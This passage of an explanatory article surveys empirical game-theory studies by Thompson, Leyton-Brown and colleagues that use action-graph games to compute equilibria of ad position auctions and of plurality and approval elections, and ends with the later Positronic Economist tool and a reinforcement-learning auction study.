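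Thompson and Leyton-Brown also tested two auctions besides the three standard ones. In the log-normal Varian games, a first-price auction with quality weights had 97% efficiency and 30% revenue. Neither varied much between equilibria, so its worst-case revenue was far above the weighted second-price auction's 17%. For the cascade model, Gomes and colleagues had proposed dividing an ad's quality by the probability that users stop reading after it. With log-normal values, this rule raised median efficiency from 95% to 99.6% but cut revenue from 32% to 25%, even though Gomes and colleagues had proved that it has a revenue-optimal equilibrium. That equilibrium may require some bidders to bid more than a click is worth to them.

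### Discrete bids, known values and many equilibria

An action graph needs a finite list of bids, whereas auction theory usually lets bidders bid any amount. Real advertisers bid in whole cents, so discrete bids are not necessarily less realistic, but the number of bid levels could affect the results. Thompson and Leyton-Brown therefore varied the number from 5 to 40. In Varian's model and the cascade model, the ranking of the auctions stabilized above 10 levels and the measured values above 20, except for the first-price auction, whose results kept changing. The choice of rule for rounding prices changed revenue by 10% to 25%, but efficiency and clicks by at most 2.5%. The ranking also stayed the same with two to ten bidders.

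The assumption that all bidders know each other's values is harder to test. Advertisers never see each other's values directly, and bidders come and go. The usual defence is that advertisers meet in nearly identical auctions up to millions of times a day and can adjust their bids until the bids settle. Thompson and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that models with private values can give qualitatively different outcomes, and left Bayesian games for later work.

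The study listed all pure equilibria to address the problem of multiple equilibria, and doing so changed its conclusions. A 2009 version could only sample equilibria and found almost none with low efficiency, but the full lists contained some that were substantially worse. The median counts every equilibrium equally, although real bidders may be much more likely to reach some than others. The mixed equilibria are still only a sample, since some games have infinitely many.

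### Strategic voting

In a plurality election, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If ten voters all vote for the candidate they all like least, nobody can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium. Thompson, Lev and colleagues studied how to exclude such outcomes and which equilibria remain in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (2013).

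One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated games with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences. A voter gets a payoff of 5 if their favourite wins, 4 if their second choice wins, and so on down to 1, with ties broken at random. Voters also get an extra 0.000001 for voting honestly, which is too little to stop anyone from voting strategically when it would change the result. So in equilibrium, only voters whose vote affects the outcome vote dishonestly.

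If ten voters each vote for one of five candidates, the normal form of the game has about 98 million payoffs. The action graph has a node for each way of voting, with separate sets of nodes for voters with different preferences, and five function nodes that add up the candidates' votes. For any one voter, the other nine can produce C(13, 4) = 715 different vote totals. Even if all ten voters have different preferences, there are only 50 voting nodes, so 50 × 715 = 35,750 payoffs are enough.

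Without the honesty bonus, each game had more than a million pure equilibria, over a tenth of all action profiles. Removing weakly dominated votes, such as a vote for one's least favourite candidate, still left more than 100,000. With the bonus, no game had more than 30, the median game had three, and 1.1% of the games had none.

Games without a pure equilibrium were much more common when the number of voters was odd. Suppose three voters favour A, two favour B, and two (X and Y) favour C. X prefers B to A, and Y prefers A to B. If everyone is honest, A wins. X can force a tie by voting for B, and Y can then make A win by voting for A. X's vote for B now achieves nothing, so X goes back to C, and then Y does too because A wins without Y's vote. As long as the others vote honestly, this cycle repeats, as in Matching Pennies. Strategic votes on both sides matter in a tie between two candidates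 and can last, but when the margin is one vote, strategic voters on the losing side may as well be honest.

The remaining equilibria tended to elect reasonable candidates:

- The candidate who would win if everyone were honest won in 42% of equilibria, compared with 22% without the bonus.
- Honest voting was itself an equilibrium in 63% of the games.
- The outcome with the lowest total payoff was impossible in equilibrium in 93% of the games, but the best outcome was impossible in 30%.
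- In 55% of the games, some candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Such a candidate won in at least one equilibrium in 51% of all games, but in every equilibrium in only 36%.

Even with the bonus, only 4.4% of the games had a single possible outcome. The bonus did little to reduce the number of equilibria in approval voting, where voters may name several candidates. Those games had more than 200,000 equilibria each.

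In 50 further games, voters knew their own preferences but only the probabilities of everyone else's. Each voter had one of six possible preference orders, and Thompson and colleagues looked for symmetric pure equilibria, in which voters with the same order vote alike. Every game had fewer than 28 such equilibria. Only two or three candidates received votes in 95% of them, and most games had an equilibrium for each of the ten possible pairs of candidates. The researchers also proved that, for any given pair, it is an equilibrium for all voters to vote for whichever of the two they prefer, if the honesty bonus is small enough and each of the two has some chance of being the one a voter prefers. Two candidates can therefore split all the votes even if everyone would prefer a third.

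Ten voters resemble a committee more than a national electorate. In a large election, a single vote is much less likely to decide the outcome, so even a slight preference for voting honestly could outweigh the reasons to vote strategically. The random preferences are also a simplification, and Thompson and colleagues suggest testing more structured ones, such as those of voters who rank parties from left to right.

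### Later uses

Each of these studies needed someone who knew how to turn a set of rules into a compact action graph. *The Positronic Economist* (Thompson, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2017) automated this step. A user describes a mechanism in a Python-based language, and the software looks for structure that lets it represent the game compactly.

Even so, few later applications seem to exist, and published examples from 2020 to 2026 are hard to find. The mathematics database MaRDI lists 22 works that cite the main action-graph paper by Jiang and colleagues. Most of these works have titles about representations, algorithms or theory, and only the advertising study mentions an auction or an election in its title.

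Some researchers use other methods for more complicated auctions. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies auctions in which bidders compete for bundles of goods over many rounds. It cites both 2017 papers but considers it unlikely that the Bayes-Nash equilibria of realistic auctions of this kind can be found. Instead, it simulates bidders that learn by trial and error.
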